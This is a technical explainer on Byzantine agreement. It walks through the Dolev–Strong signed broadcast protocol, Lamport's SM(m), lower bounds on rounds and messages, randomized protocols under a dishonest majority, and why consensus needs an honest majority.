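To prove agreement, we can assume the sender is faulty, since validity covers the case of an honest sender. The main step is to show that if one honest party accepts a value, every other honest party also receives an acceptable chain for it. Suppose an honest party P accepts v in round k, and let Q be another honest party.

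- If k is at most t, P still has time to forward v. It adds its signature, and the chain reaches Q in round k + 1 with the k + 1 signatures it needs. If Q's signature was already in the chain, Q had accepted v earlier.
- If k is t + 1, P has no time left. But the chain it received has t + 1 distinct signers, and at most t parties are faulty, so at least one signer is honest. That signer accepted v in an earlier round and sent it to everyone, including Q. (If the signer is Q itself, Q already has v.)

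P and Q can hold different sets, because each party stops adding values once it has two, but their outputs always match. For instance, if P holds "attack" and "retreat" while Q holds "attack" and "wait", both output the default. If P holds two values, Q has received chains for both, so it also holds two. If P holds exactly one value, Q holds it too. Q can't hold a second, because P would then have received a chain for that value and would also hold two. If P holds nothing, Q holds nothing either.

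Unlike in the unsigned protocols, the share of traitors makes no difference here, because the argument compares t with the number of signatures and never with n.

The protocol needs its last round, round t + 1. If it stopped after round t, a faulty sender and t − 1 other faulty parties could produce a chain of t signatures and show it to only one honest party in round t. That party would accept the value, but the other honest parties would not learn of it. Dolev and Strong also prove that no protocol can guarantee agreement in t rounds, provided at least two parties are honest.

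### An example with two traitors out of four

This example has a sender S and three lieutenants, L1, L2 and L3, with t = 2, so the protocol runs for three rounds. S and L1 are faulty. The notation retreat:S:L1, from "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982), means "retreat" signed by S and then by L1.

In round 1, S sends a signed "attack" to L2 and L3 and privately sends a signed "retreat" to L1. In round 2, L1 adds its signature to "retreat" and sends it only to L2.

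| Round | New value arriving | L2's set | L3's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack:S reaches L2 and L3 | attack | attack |
| 2 | retreat:S:L1 reaches L2 | attack, retreat | attack |
| 3 | retreat:S:L1:L2 reaches L3 | attack, retreat | attack, retreat |

In round 2, L2 and L3 also forward "attack" to each other, which changes nothing because both already have it. L2 accepts "retreat" in that round because the chain has two signatures. L2 then adds a third signature, so L3 accepts the chain in round 3. Both honest parties now have two values, so they output the default.

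Now suppose L1 waits until round 3 to send retreat:S:L1 to L2. L2 rejects it because a chain needs three signatures in round 3 and this one has two, so L2 and L3 both output "attack". If L2 accepted the message, it would hold two values and output the default. L3 would still hold only "attack" and output that, because L2 would have no round left in which to warn it.

L2 now has proof that S signed two conflicting orders, but it must still output "attack" because L3 doesn't have that proof. When the sender is faulty, any output is acceptable as long as all honest lieutenants output the same one.

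L1 could get L2 to accept "retreat" in round 3 only with a third signature. S and L1 have already signed, and L2 rejects any chain that contains its own signature, so the third would have to come from L3. But L3 signs a value only after accepting it, and then sends it to everyone, so both honest parties would again hold two values.

### The earlier algorithm SM(m)

Lamport and colleagues had already designed a very similar algorithm for the generals, called SM(m) for "signed messages", where m is the number of traitors, written t elsewhere. The commander signs an order and sends it to all the lieutenants. A lieutenant who receives a signed order that is new to him adds it to his set of orders. If fewer than m lieutenants have signed it, he signs it too and sends it to every lieutenant who hasn't signed it. When no more messages will come, he applies a fixed rule to his set to choose an order.

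The rule for choosing an order from the set received must return the order if there is only one, and "retreat" if there are none. If there are several, the lieutenants can use any rule they all share, such as taking the median when the orders are times of attack. All loyal lieutenants need the same set, so they have to relay every new order. In the Dolev–Strong protocol, parties only need to know whether there were no values, one value or more than one, so they can stop relaying after two.

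The lieutenants can also leave out the last signature, because the recipient won't relay a full-length chain and the authenticated channel already identifies its sender. In SM(1), this means only the commander needs to sign.

In section 4 of their paper, Lamport and colleagues describe SM(m) and give two ways for a lieutenant to know that no more messages will come. The lieutenants can report every message they will not send, or use time limits. Decentralized Thoughts observes that this section doesn't seem to mention the crucial rule that a chain of k signatures is no longer acceptable after round k. Without this rule, a commander can use the last-round attack. In the proof, a loyal lieutenant who receives a new order passes it on to the others, but this doesn't help if they have already stopped accepting messages.

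The missing deadline appears in section 6, which deals with real computers. A processor there waits for a message with k signatures until the time

T₀ + k(μ + τ)

on its own clock. T₀ is the time at which the commander starts, μ is the longest time that it can take to generate and deliver a message, and τ is the largest difference between the clocks of two nonfaulty processors. If the message hasn't arrived by then, the processor may assume that nobody sent it. Say μ is four seconds and τ is one. A message with one signature then has to arrive within five seconds, one with two signatures within ten, and one with three within fifteen. In the four-party example, a "retreat" with two signatures that reaches L2 after twelve seconds is too late, although L2 is still waiting for messages with three.

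SM(m) can also require many more messages, up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − m − 1) according to Lamport and colleagues. With ten generals, that is 3,024 messages for three traitors and 362,880 for eight. In Dolev and Strong's protocol, each honest party sends at most two messages to each of the others, so with ten parties the honest ones send at most 180 in total, however many traitors there are.

The larger figures are upper limits that matter only if there are many possible orders. A lieutenant relays each order once, so if the only orders are "attack" and "retreat", he relays at most two, as in Dolev and Strong's protocol. The number can grow very large if a treacherous commander can invent new orders.

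### When only one or two parties are honest

The proof holds for any t below n, but the guarantee is trivial when t is n − 1 because the only honest party has nobody to agree with. If that party is the sender, it outputs its own value. Otherwise, any output is acceptable. Lamport and colleagues therefore call the problem vacuous when there are fewer than m + 2 generals, where m is the number of traitors.

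The guarantee is useful as long as at least two parties are honest. Suppose eight of ten parties are traitors. If one of the two honest parties is the sender, the other outputs the sender's value, whatever the traitors do. If the sender is a traitor, the two honest parties still produce the same output, although the traitors can choose it. With two traitors, the smallest group that includes two honest parties has four members, as in the four-party example. Without signatures, tolerating two traitors would require at least seven parties.

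A group that does not know how many traitors to expect can run the protocol for n − 1 rounds, as Katz does. In the last round, a party accepts only a chain signed by everyone except itself, so the chain must include the signature of any other honest party.

The protocol's guarantees apply only to honest parties that take part in the rounds. Someone who asks for the result afterwards may get different answers from different parties, and the signature chains don't show which answer is right. As Decentralized Thoughts notes, a party can't later prove when it received a message, and a chain that arrived too late looks the same as one that arrived on time.

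People who don't take part can still get a reliable result by watching the protocol as it runs, but they need earlier deadlines than the participants. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explains why in *A Guide to 99% Fault Tolerant Consensus* (2018). In his version, participants accept a chain of k signatures until k × D seconds after the start. If observers had the same deadlines, traitors could send a chain to one observer just before the deadline. The observer would accept it and pass it on, but too late for the honest participants to accept it.

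The solution is to make D at least twice the network delay plus any difference between clocks, and to set each observer's deadline half of D before the participants' deadline. With D = 8 seconds, an observer accepts a chain of two signatures until second 12. It forwards the chain, which reaches an honest participant before second 16, the participants' deadline for two signatures. The participant adds a third signature, and the chain reaches all the other observers before second 20, their deadline for three. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (2024) staggers the deadlines in the same way, and builds a blockchain by having every participant start a new broadcast each time the previous ones finish.

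Buterin also suggests using the high tolerance to let 512 participants, drawn at random from a large population, run the protocol on its behalf. If only 5% of the population is honest, the chance that the draw contains no honest participant is about four in a trillion. But with 512 participants at eight seconds per signature, the protocol takes about 68 minutes.

### Networks with missing links

So far, every party has had a direct link to every other. SM(m) needs only a small change to work on a network where some pairs have no link. Each general sends messages to his neighbours, who relay them, and the algorithm has to run for longer.

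The loyal generals must still be able to reach each other through loyal intermediaries. Lamport and colleagues point out that no algorithm can work without this. If every route between two loyal lieutenants passes through traitors, the traitors can block all messages between the two.

The extra time depends on how far apart the loyal generals are. The algorithm needs t + d rounds, where d is the largest number of links a message must cross between any two loyal generals by the shortest route through loyal generals. If every pair has a direct link, d is 1 and the total is t + 1, as before. *Using Throughput-Centric Byzantine Broadcast to Tolerate Malicious Majority in Blockchains* (2021) gives the same number of rounds for Dolev and Strong's protocol on such a network.

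The reasoning is close to the earlier proof. When a loyal general accepts an order, the other loyal generals relay it, and it reaches all of them within d more rounds. This is soon enough if he accepted the order by round t. If he accepted it later, the order has at least t + 1 signatures, and one of the first t + 1 signers must be loyal. That signer had the order by round t, so the order reaches every loyal general in time.

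For example, suppose six generals stand in a ring, and each can send messages only to the two beside him. If one is a traitor, the other five form a line with four links, so d = 4 and the algorithm takes five rounds. If all six had direct links to each other, the algorithm would take two rounds. Lamport and colleagues' unsigned algorithm wouldn't work on the ring, because even with one traitor it requires every general to have at least three neighbours.

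The generals can't calculate d in advance because it depends on who the traitors are. But if the loyal generals are connected, t + d is at most n − 1, so n − 1 rounds are enough. *Atomic broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues, 1995) presents protocols for networks of any shape that also tolerate any number of faults, as long as the faults don't split the network.

If the network splits, part of the guarantee still holds. When two traitors are on opposite sides of the ring, the four loyal generals form two separate pairs. The members of each pair still obey the same order, though one pair may attack while the other retreats. If the commander is loyal, his partner obeys him. The traitors can keep his order from the other pair, but they can't replace it because they can't forge his signature.

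## What tolerance costs in rounds and messages

The Dolev–Strong protocol works for any number of faulty parties, but it takes one more round than the number of faulty parties it is designed to tolerate. If 98 of 100 parties may be faulty, one broadcast takes 99 rounds, or about 13 minutes at the eight seconds per round in Buterin's example. No deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee agreement in fewer rounds. Lynch and Fischer had already proved this for unsigned messages, and Dolev and Strong extended the proof to messages of any kind. They found the result somewhat surprising because it holds even if faulty parties only fail to relay messages.

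### Why t rounds are too few

The proof starts from a run in which everyone is honest, then deletes messages one at a time. Each time, at least one honest party doesn't notice the deletion, so its output stays the same, and the other honest parties have to agree with it.

One round is not enough to tolerate one fault among a sender and two lieutenants, L1 and L2. Suppose a one-round protocol could. If the sender is honest and has the value 0, both lieutenants output 0. If the sender instead omits its message to L1, L2 receives exactly what it did before, so it still outputs 0, and L1 must do the same. If the sender also omits its message to L2, L1 sees no change, so both still output 0, although the sender has sent nothing. Starting from the value 1, the same argument shows that both lieutenants output 1 when the sender sends nothing, which is a contradiction.

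*Dolev Strong Broadcast Protocol*, a set of notes on a 1983 paper by Dolev and Strong, sketches the case of two rounds, four parties and two faults. The sketch deletes the sender's first-round messages directly, which skips a step. If L1 misses a message in round 1, it may send different messages in round 2, and then everyone may notice. The deletion therefore takes three steps:

1. Delete L1's second-round messages one at a time. Each deletion affects only one recipient, so the output stays 0. L1 is now faulty.
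2. Delete the sender's first-round message to L1. The sender is now faulty too, but nobody else notices, because L1 sends nothing afterwards.
3. Restore L1's second-round messages one at a time, with the content an honest L1 would send after hearing nothing from the sender. L1 is now honest again.

We repeat this for L2 and L3, then delete the sender's second-round messages. This leaves a silent sender and three honest lieutenants who output 0. The same procedure starting from 1 gives the same contradiction as before.

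With three rounds, the argument would need a third faulty party. To delete the sender's message to L1, we would first have to silence L1 in rounds 2 and 3, and silencing it in round 2 would require first silencing one of its recipients in round 3. The sender, L1 and that recipient would all be faulty at once, which is one more faulty party than the protocol has to tolerate.

Signatures make no difference because the faulty parties never forge anything. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives a proof in which they can only crash.

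### Finishing early when few parties are faulty

The bound of t + 1 rounds applies to the worst run. A protocol may be built to tolerate 98 traitors, but a given run may have only two. *Early Stopping for Any Number of Corruptions*, by Loss and Nielsen, studies how soon the protocol can finish in such runs. Let f be the number of parties actually faulty. If all honest parties must output in the same round, some runs take t + 1 rounds even when f is zero. If they may finish at different times, the lower bound falls to f + 2 rounds, or t + 1 if that is smaller.

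The main obstacle to finishing early is a silent sender, because a party that has heard nothing can't tell whether one of the sender's accomplices is about to show a signed value to someone else. With an honest majority, t + 1 signed complaints prove that the sender is faulty, since at least one comes from an honest party. There may not be t + 1 honest parties to complain if the majority is faulty.

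Loss and Nielsen instead divide the parties into two sets, such that everyone in the first set has accused everyone in the second. An honest party accepts a division only if it is in the first set. Honest parties never accuse each other, so if one of them is in the first set, they all are, and they will all accept the same division as proof. The protocol tolerates up to n − 1 traitors with an ordinary key list. It finishes in a number of rounds proportional to f² or t, whichever is smaller. There is still a gap between f² and the lower bound of f + 2.

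### How much the parties must send

*Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement* (Dolev and Reischuk, 1982) proves lower bounds on the number of signatures and messages. Both proofs show how traitors can mislead a party that receives too little information.

The argument about signatures uses two fault-free runs, one in which the sender has 0 and one in which it has 1. Suppose that, over both runs, party P exchanges signatures with at most t others. If those others are all traitors, they can behave toward P as in the first run and toward everyone else as in the second. They don't need to forge anything, because P sees only their signatures and only they see P's. P then outputs 0 while the other honest parties output 1, so agreement fails.

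Each party must therefore exchange signatures with at least t + 1 others over the two runs. Adding this up over all n parties counts each exchange twice, so the parties send at least n(t + 1)/2 signatures over the two runs, and at least n(t + 1)/4 in one of them.

One message can carry many signatures, so the number of messages needs a separate argument. Each party has a default output that it gives if it receives no messages. For one of the two values, say 0, at least half of the n − 1 receivers have a different default. Each of those receivers must get a message when the sender has 0, so at least (n − 1)/2 messages are needed.

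Now suppose 1 + t/2 of those receivers are faulty. They follow the protocol except that they don't communicate with each other, and each ignores the first t/2 messages from the rest of the group. The sender is honest and has input 0, so all honest parties output 0. If the rest of the group sends one of the faulty receivers, Q, at most t/2 messages, Q behaves exactly like an honest party that has received no messages.

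In another run, Q is honest, but the parties that would have written to it are faulty and withhold those messages. At most t parties are faulty, namely the t/2 other receivers and at most t/2 parties that withhold messages. The remaining honest parties see no difference from the earlier run and output 0, but Q receives nothing and outputs something else. To prevent this, honest parties must send at least 1 + t/2 messages to each of the 1 + t/2 receivers, or (1 + t/2)² in total.

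Combining the two minimums gives a lower bound of order n + t² on the number of messages. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) notes that the quadratic part holds even if faulty parties only omit messages. When a majority is honest, Dolev and Reischuk reach this order with a protocol in which 2t + 1 parties agree among themselves and then inform the rest. The result carries t + 1 signatures, at least one of them from an honest party, so the others can trust it.

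According to *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (2026), any protocol in which every party receives a message needs on the order of n + t² messages, so this requirement alone makes the number of messages grow quadratically in t.

### Easier agreement problems cost as much

The 1982 proof covers broadcast, and for four decades it was unclear whether easier problems needed fewer messages. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) settled this using weak consensus. In this problem, the parties must always agree, but their inputs restrict the output only if everyone is honest and has the same input. The 1982 argument fails for weak consensus because its runs contain visible faults, and a weak consensus protocol may switch to a default value as soon as anyone notices one.

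Civit and colleagues assume that the honest parties send fewer than t²/32 messages and derive a contradiction. They take two groups, B and C, of t/4 parties each. A group can be isolated from some round on, meaning its members ignore all messages from outside the group. With so few messages, most members of an isolated group must still output the same value as the honest parties. Otherwise, as with Q, the missing messages could be blamed on their senders instead.

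If both groups are isolated from the start, the honest parties must output a fixed default, say 1. If nobody is ever isolated and all inputs are 0, they must output 0. So for some round R, isolating both groups from round R leads to 1, but isolating them from round R+1 leads to 0. If C is isolated from round R and B from round R+1, the members of C see what they would see if both groups were isolated from round R, so most of them output 1. Likewise, most members of B output 0, so the honest parties can't match both groups.

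If an agreement problem is solvable and no single output is acceptable in every case, any solution to it can be converted into a solution to weak consensus without extra messages. Weak consensus needs at least order t² messages, with or without signatures, so every such problem does too.

### The bill for ten and for a hundred parties

The table applies these results to t = n − 2, the most demanding useful case, where as few as two parties may be honest. The Dolev–Strong rows follow from the rule, as in Katz's version, that each party forwards at most two values to everyone else.

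| | n = 10, t = 8 | n = 100, t = 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds, for Dolev–Strong and as the minimum for any deterministic protocol | 9 | 99 |
| Minimum messages in the worst run, any deterministic protocol | 25 | 2,500 |
| Minimum signatures in the worst run, any deterministic protocol | 23 | 2,475 |
| Messages in Dolev–Strong with no faults | 90 | 9,900 |
| Signatures in Dolev–Strong with no faults | 171 | 19,701 |
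| Most signatures that traitors can make honest parties send in Dolev–Strong | 630 | 514,800 |

Without faults, the sender's messages carry one signature each and the forwarded copies carry two. For a hundred parties, this gives 99 + 2 × 99 × 99 = 19,701 signatures. The parties send nothing after round 2, but they must still wait through the remaining 97 rounds.

The last row describes an attack with four traitors out of ten, or 49 out of a hundred. The traitors, including the sender, all sign two conflicting values before showing both to one honest party. Every honest party then has to forward two long chains to everyone else. More traitors could make the chains longer, but fewer honest parties would forward them. If a signature takes 64 bytes, the attack on a hundred parties produces about 33 megabytes of signatures. For groups of this size, the waiting time is usually a bigger problem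 than the traffic.

### Fewer bits with an honest majority

The number of messages in Dolev–Strong grows with n², but each can carry up to t + 1 signatures, so the number of bits grows with n³. In *Optimal Communication Complexity of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*, Momose and Ren reduced this to order κn² bits for consensus, where κ is the length of a signature. One of their protocols tolerates any faulty minority, but it uses threshold signatures, which compress many parties' signatures into one of normal length and require a trusted dealer to hand out related keys. The other uses ordinary signatures and tolerates slightly fewer faults, at most (1/2 − ε)n for a fixed ε > 0.

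In November 2026, Dufay and Wattenhofer showed that a protocol using ordinary signatures can tolerate any faulty minority with less than cubic communication. Their deterministic protocol takes order n rounds and sends about κ^1.303 × n^2.303 bits. With a hundred parties, n³ is a million, n^2.303 is about 40,000 and n² is 10,000. These figures compare growth rates and leave out signature length and constant factors, so they don't show which protocol sends the fewest bits in practice.

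A party needs t + 1 ordinary signatures to prove that a value is acceptable, and if everyone sends such a proof to everyone else, communication is cubic again. Dufay and Wattenhofer divide the parties into groups that agree on a proof before passing it on in pieces. They also let signed accusations replace some of the votes. Suppose two of five parties may be faulty, and a proof contains a vote for 0 from party 1, an abstention from party 2 and an accusation by party 3 against party 4. Honest parties accuse only faulty ones, so party 3 or party 4 is faulty. At most one other party is faulty, so at least one of parties 1 and 2 is honest. An honest party abstains only after learning that the honest inputs differ, in which case either value is acceptable. So 0 is acceptable whichever of the two is honest.

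### What randomness buys

Randomization can reduce the number of rounds much more than the number of messages. In the protocol with t + 1 kings, the traitors might hold the first t turns. If the parties instead pick each leader at random, and a majority is honest, each attempt is more likely than not to find an honest leader, so the expected number of attempts stays constant as the group grows. Runs of t + 1 rounds are still possible, as Decentralized Thoughts points out, but they become exponentially unlikely.

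In *Byzantine agreement in synchronous and authenticated setting with optimal fault tolerance*, Abraham and co-authors give a protocol for 2t + 1 parties, of which t may be corrupt. It reaches agreement in an expected 10 rounds against a static adversary, which chooses its victims before the start, and an expected 16 against an adaptive adversary, which can corrupt parties as the protocol runs. A deterministic protocol needs 50 rounds when 49 of 99 parties are corrupt. Earlier randomised protocols for this setting took an expected 29 rounds and sent order n⁴ messages or more, where n is the number of parties, while this protocol sends order n².

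Abraham and co-authors also prove that order n² communication is unavoidable against their adaptive adversary. Such bounds often assume that the adversary can corrupt a party and delete the messages that party has just sent. In *Strong Efficiency Lower Bounds for Byzantine Agreement*, Ducros, Loss and Rambaud (2026) prove new limits for some settings in which the adversary can't delete messages.

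### Randomness with a faulty majority

Broadcast is still possible when a majority may be faulty, but random choices help less. *Round Complexity of Authenticated Broadcast with a Dishonest Majority* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2007) gave a protocol that takes on the order of k² expected rounds when at most n/2 + k of the n parties are faulty. Fitzi and Nielsen later reduced this to order k. Both results are useful only when the faulty parties barely outnumber the honest ones. If 51% are faulty, k is 1% of n, so the number of rounds grows with the size of the group.

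Garay and colleagues also proved that even randomised protocols need order 2n/(n − t) rounds. When t = n − 2, this bound is order n, so randomness can't remove the linear growth for the cases in the table.

The gains are larger when a fixed share of a large group is honest. The protocol in Chan, Pass and Shi's *Sublinear-Round Byzantine Agreement under Corrupt Majority* tolerates (1 − ε)n traitors, where ε is the honest share. With a failure probability of δ, it takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε rounds even in the worst case.

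The protocol selects a random committee, and only its members' signatures count in a Dolev–Strong broadcast. Most of the committee may be faulty, so outsiders can't just follow its majority, as they could with an honest majority. Instead, they follow the broadcast themselves and forward every new value without adding signatures. Each round has two steps, one for everyone to forward and one for the committee to sign. The broadcast stays consistent as long as the committee has at least one honest member.

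If 10% of a large group is honest, a random committee of 200 has less than a one in a billion chance of containing no honest party. The broadcast takes about 400 steps, whether the group has a thousand members or a million. Dolev–Strong would be faster for groups smaller than about 450.

An adaptive adversary could corrupt the whole committee once it knew the members. Chan and colleagues prevent this with a private lottery, in which each party learns whether it may sign and can prove it later. The lottery has a separate draw for each of the values 0 and 1, so corrupting a party that has just signed 0 gives the adversary no better chance of a signature on 1 than corrupting any other party. The lottery requires a somewhat stronger setup than an ordinary key list. The protocol also assumes that the adversary cannot delete a message that has already been sent, although it may corrupt the sender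 after seeing the message and send more in its name.

Wan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Constant Round Byzantine Broadcast under Dishonest Majority*, removed the dependence on δ from the expected time. Their protocol takes on the order of (n/(n − t))² rounds in expectation, for t below n − 1. It relies on the same assumption about deleted messages and on the Decision Linear cryptographic assumption, and it needs a trusted party to generate everyone's keys. Each party keeps a graph of which parties still trust each other. If one party complains about another, at least one of the two must be faulty, so the others can delete the link between them. Honest parties always stay directly linked, and the protocol keeps the remaining paths short so that information spreads quickly.

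The expected time is constant only in that it doesn't grow with n when the honest share is fixed. If 10% are honest, the formula gives 100, before any constant factor. If two of a hundred are honest, it gives 2,500, far more than Dolev–Strong's 99 rounds.

*Sublinear-Round Broadcast without Trusted Setup* (Alexandru, Loss and colleagues, 2024) removed the trusted dealer while keeping the number of rounds below order n. Wan and colleagues have a separate protocol for an adversary that can delete messages. Its rounds grow only with a power of a logarithm, but it relies on time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve before a set time. They leave open whether any protocol can beat linear time without these puzzles when such an adversary controls 51% of the parties, and whether an expected constant number of rounds is possible under any reasonable assumptions. When very few parties are honest, there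 is also a gap between the lower bound of n/(n − t) and their own result, which is the square of that figure.

Dolev–Strong tolerates a faulty majority without random choices, but its traffic grows with n³, while the lower bound on messages grows only with n². *Nearly Quadratic Broadcast Without Trusted Setup Under Dishonest Majority* (Tsimos, Loss and Papamanthou, 2020) gives a protocol that needs only about κn² bits, but it is secure only if the adversary chooses in advance which parties to corrupt. Dufay and Wattenhofer's saving doesn't carry over to a faulty majority, because their proofs depend on honest parties outnumbering faulty ones.

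## Why signatures cannot give consensus against a faulty majority

Every consensus protocol needs an honest majority (t < n/2), however many rounds and signatures it uses. Dufay and Wattenhofer's protocol does, and so does the signed protocol in *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (2026), from the same year. Katz remarks that consensus "only makes sense if t < n/2" and leaves the reason as an exercise. Signed broadcast has no such limit, so the limit must come from what consensus requires of the output.

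### Half against half

Suppose ten parties run a consensus protocol that should tolerate any five faulty ones, so n = 2t. Parties 1 to 5 have the input 0, and parties 6 to 10 have the input 1. All ten follow the protocol exactly, sign with their own keys and send every message on time. Someone who saw every message still couldn't tell which of these cases is the real one:

| Faulty parties | Honest inputs | Required output |
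|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | all 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 | all 1 | 1 |
| none | five 0s and five 1s | 0 or 1, but the same for everyone |

The faulty parties look honest because a faulty party can do anything, including following the protocol with an input it has made up.

If parties 6 to 10 are faulty, parties 1 to 5 must output 0. They receive the same messages when nobody is faulty, so they output 0 then too. Likewise, parties 6 to 10 must output 1 if parties 1 to 5 are faulty, so they also output 1 when nobody is. The two halves therefore output different values when all ten parties are honest, which breaks consistency.

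The argument has four premises:

- The protocol has to work whichever five parties are faulty.
- If all honest inputs are equal, the output must be that input.
- All honest parties must output the same value.
- A party's output depends only on its own input, its own random choices and the messages it receives.

Unforgeable signatures rule out none of these three cases, because each party signs only its own messages with its own key. A signature shows who stated an input, but not whether the input is true. The faulty parties here only have to lie about their own inputs, whereas the proof of the one-third bound requires a faulty receiver to produce messages in the honest sender's name, which signatures prevent.

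More rounds don't help either, because the argument works for any number of them. Random choices don't help for a similar reason. Suppose the parties toss coins and, when nobody is faulty, all output 0 with probability p and all output 1 otherwise. The same probabilities apply in the other two cases. The output is then wrong with probability p if parties 1 to 5 are faulty, and with probability 1 − p if parties 6 to 10 are. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more.

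Even preventing equivocation would not change the limit. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012) note in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* that n > 2t is sufficient if the parties have a global broadcast channel, on which everyone receives the same messages. This condition is also necessary, because the faulty parties in the table never send conflicting messages.

The argument covers any group with n ≤ 2t, since we can split it into two camps of at most t parties each. Parties that merely crash do less damage than traitors. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2022), in *Brief Announcement*, show that a signed synchronous protocol can tolerate f traitors and k crashed parties only if n > 2f + k. A crashed party takes one vote away from the honest side, while a traitor also adds one to the other side. With ten parties, three of which may crash, a protocol can therefore tolerate three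 traitors but not four.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) states in its abstract that signed messages solve the problem for any number of traitors. This does not contradict the argument above, because the result concerns a single commander's order. For a common plan based on every general's opinion, Lamport and colleagues ask only for protection against a "small number of traitors". Three traitors can outvote two loyal generals who agree completely.

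### Five parties and three traitors

Suppose five parties each inspect a bridge and report "safe" or "unsafe", and up to three of them may be traitors. Each party announces its finding in its own Dolev–Strong broadcast. After four rounds, every honest party holds the same list:

(safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe, unsafe)

The broadcasts have achieved interactive consistency, but the parties still need a rule for turning the list into one output.

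If parties 3, 4 and 5 are the traitors, both honest parties found the bridge safe, so the output must be "safe". If parties 1 and 2 are the traitors, all three honest parties found it unsafe, so the output must be "unsafe". Both cases are within the limit of three traitors, and both produce this list.

Any rule must assign some output to this list, and no output is right in both cases. A majority vote gives "unsafe", which is wrong if parties 3, 4 and 5 are lying. If a rule accepts any finding with two signatures in favour, both findings qualify and it must still choose between them. Following party 1's report fails if party 1 is a traitor. Outputting "undecided" is wrong in both cases, because the honest parties are unanimous in each.

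Honest parties cannot expose a traitor by asking questions whose answers they can't check. If party 1 asks party 3 where it saw a crack, a traitorous party 3 can give the same answer as an honest party that had found one there. Further questions only make the traitor invent more details. Questions would help if party 1 could check the answers itself, but then the parties would no longer have to rely on each other's reports.

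Twelve of the 32 possible lists of five findings have an acceptable output. In two of them all the findings are the same, and in ten only one party dissents. At least two parties are honest, so a lone dissenter can't be the whole honest group, and the other four parties' finding is acceptable. The remaining twenty lists split three to two. Either camp could be the whole honest group, so no output is right in every case. If at most two parties could be traitors, at least three would be honest, so a camp of two could never be the whole honest group and the majority finding would be acceptable for all 32 lists.

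### The exact boundary

The same kind of reasoning determines which agreement problems can be solved at all. Civit and colleagues explain this alongside their lower bound on messages. They take their definitions from *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023), which addressed the same question for partially synchronous networks.

An input configuration lists only the honest parties and their inputs, so it has between n − t and n entries. A validity condition assigns a set of acceptable outputs to every configuration. For instance, if parties 1 and 2 are the only honest parties and both have the input "safe", the validity condition for consensus accepts only "safe" as an output.

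One configuration contains another if it includes all the other's parties, with the same inputs, so every configuration contains itself. With five parties and up to three traitors, the list (safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe, unsafe), read as a configuration in which everyone is honest, contains 26 configurations, one for each group of at least two parties that might be the honest ones. The only acceptable output is "safe" in one of these configurations and "unsafe" in four. The other 21 include honest parties with each input, so either output is acceptable.

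Civit and colleagues' containment condition requires a computable rule that gives each configuration an output acceptable in all the configurations contained in it. No such rule exists in the bridge example, because only "safe" is acceptable in one contained configuration and only "unsafe" is acceptable in four others.

The solvability theorem applies to every nontrivial problem in synchronous networks. A problem is trivial if some output is acceptable in every configuration, since the parties can then output it without communicating.

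- With signatures, a problem is solvable exactly when it meets the containment condition.
- Without signatures, it is solvable exactly when it meets the containment condition and n > 3t.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a protocol solves the problem, and run it with the honest parties and inputs of some configuration. Any smaller configuration contained in this one leaves out some parties, who might in fact be faulty but following the protocol with inputs they chose. The remaining parties can't tell whether this is so, so their output must be acceptable in the smaller configuration too. Simulating the protocol on each configuration therefore gives the required rule for choosing outputs.

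Interactive consistency shows that the condition is also sufficient. The parties agree on a list of all n inputs, then each applies the rule to that list, so they all get the same output. The list has each honest party's true input in its place, so it contains the actual configuration, whichever parties are honest, and the rule's output is therefore acceptable. With signatures, the parties can obtain such a list for any t < n by running one signed broadcast for each party. Without signatures, they can do so if n > 3t.

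It remains to show that unsigned protocols can solve only trivial problems when n ≤ 3t. Suppose an unsigned protocol could solve a nontrivial one. Because the problem isn't trivial, two full lists of inputs lead the protocol to different outputs when everyone is honest. The parties can then use the protocol to solve weak consensus, where the output has to match the inputs only if everyone is honest and has the same input. A party with input 0 runs the protocol with its entry from the first list, and a party with input 1 uses its entry from the second. They read the first list's output as 0 and any other output as 1. But Fischer, Lynch and Merritt had shown that weak consensus is impossible without signatures when n ≤ 3t.

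Civit and colleagues' theorem covers deterministic protocols. Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues prove in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* that both requirements are also necessary for randomised protocols. The conversion to weak consensus doesn't work for randomised protocols because they may give different outputs for the same inputs. The proof instead uses copies of the parties arranged in a ring and compares runs in which the parties make the same random choices.

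The containment condition concerns only inputs and acceptable outputs, so signatures can't make a problem that fails it solvable. Signatures help the parties agree on a common list when a third or more are faulty, but the parties must still choose an acceptable output from that list without their help.

For consensus, the theorem again gives the limit n > 2t. If n = 2t, the list of t zeros followed by t ones contains one configuration that allows only 0 and another that allows only 1. If n > 2t, the majority rule that turns broadcast into consensus works, because a unanimous honest group always fills more than half of the list.

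Even with an honest majority, the parties cannot always output the value that most honest parties hold. Suppose seven parties, up to two of them traitors, produce a list with four votes for A and three for B. If two of the A voters are traitors, the honest parties favor B by three to two. If two of the B voters are traitors, the honest parties favor A by four to one. The list is the same in both cases, so any output based on it is wrong in one of them.

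### Validity conditions compared

The table compares five validity conditions in a synchronous network with signatures and a shared key list. In each case the parties first agree on a list of inputs, and the last column gives a rule they can then apply to that list. For sender validity, the rule needs only one entry.

| Condition | Required output | Faults allowed | Rule for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
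| Sender | the sender's value, if the sender is honest | any t < n | take the sender's entry |
| Weak | v, if all n parties are honest and have input v | any t < n | take v if every entry is v, otherwise a default |
| Strong | v, if all honest parties have input v | t < n/2 | take the majority value, or a default if there is none |
| Honest-input, with m ≥ 2 possible values | the input of some honest party | t < n/m | take the most common value |
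| Externally checkable | any value that passes a public check | any t < n, if all honest inputs pass | take the first entry that passes |

The usual definition of consensus requires strong validity, but papers name the validity conditions differently. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) uses "weak validity" for what the table calls strong validity. In *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003), "strong consensus" means agreement on a value that a correct party held at the start, which is the honest-input condition.

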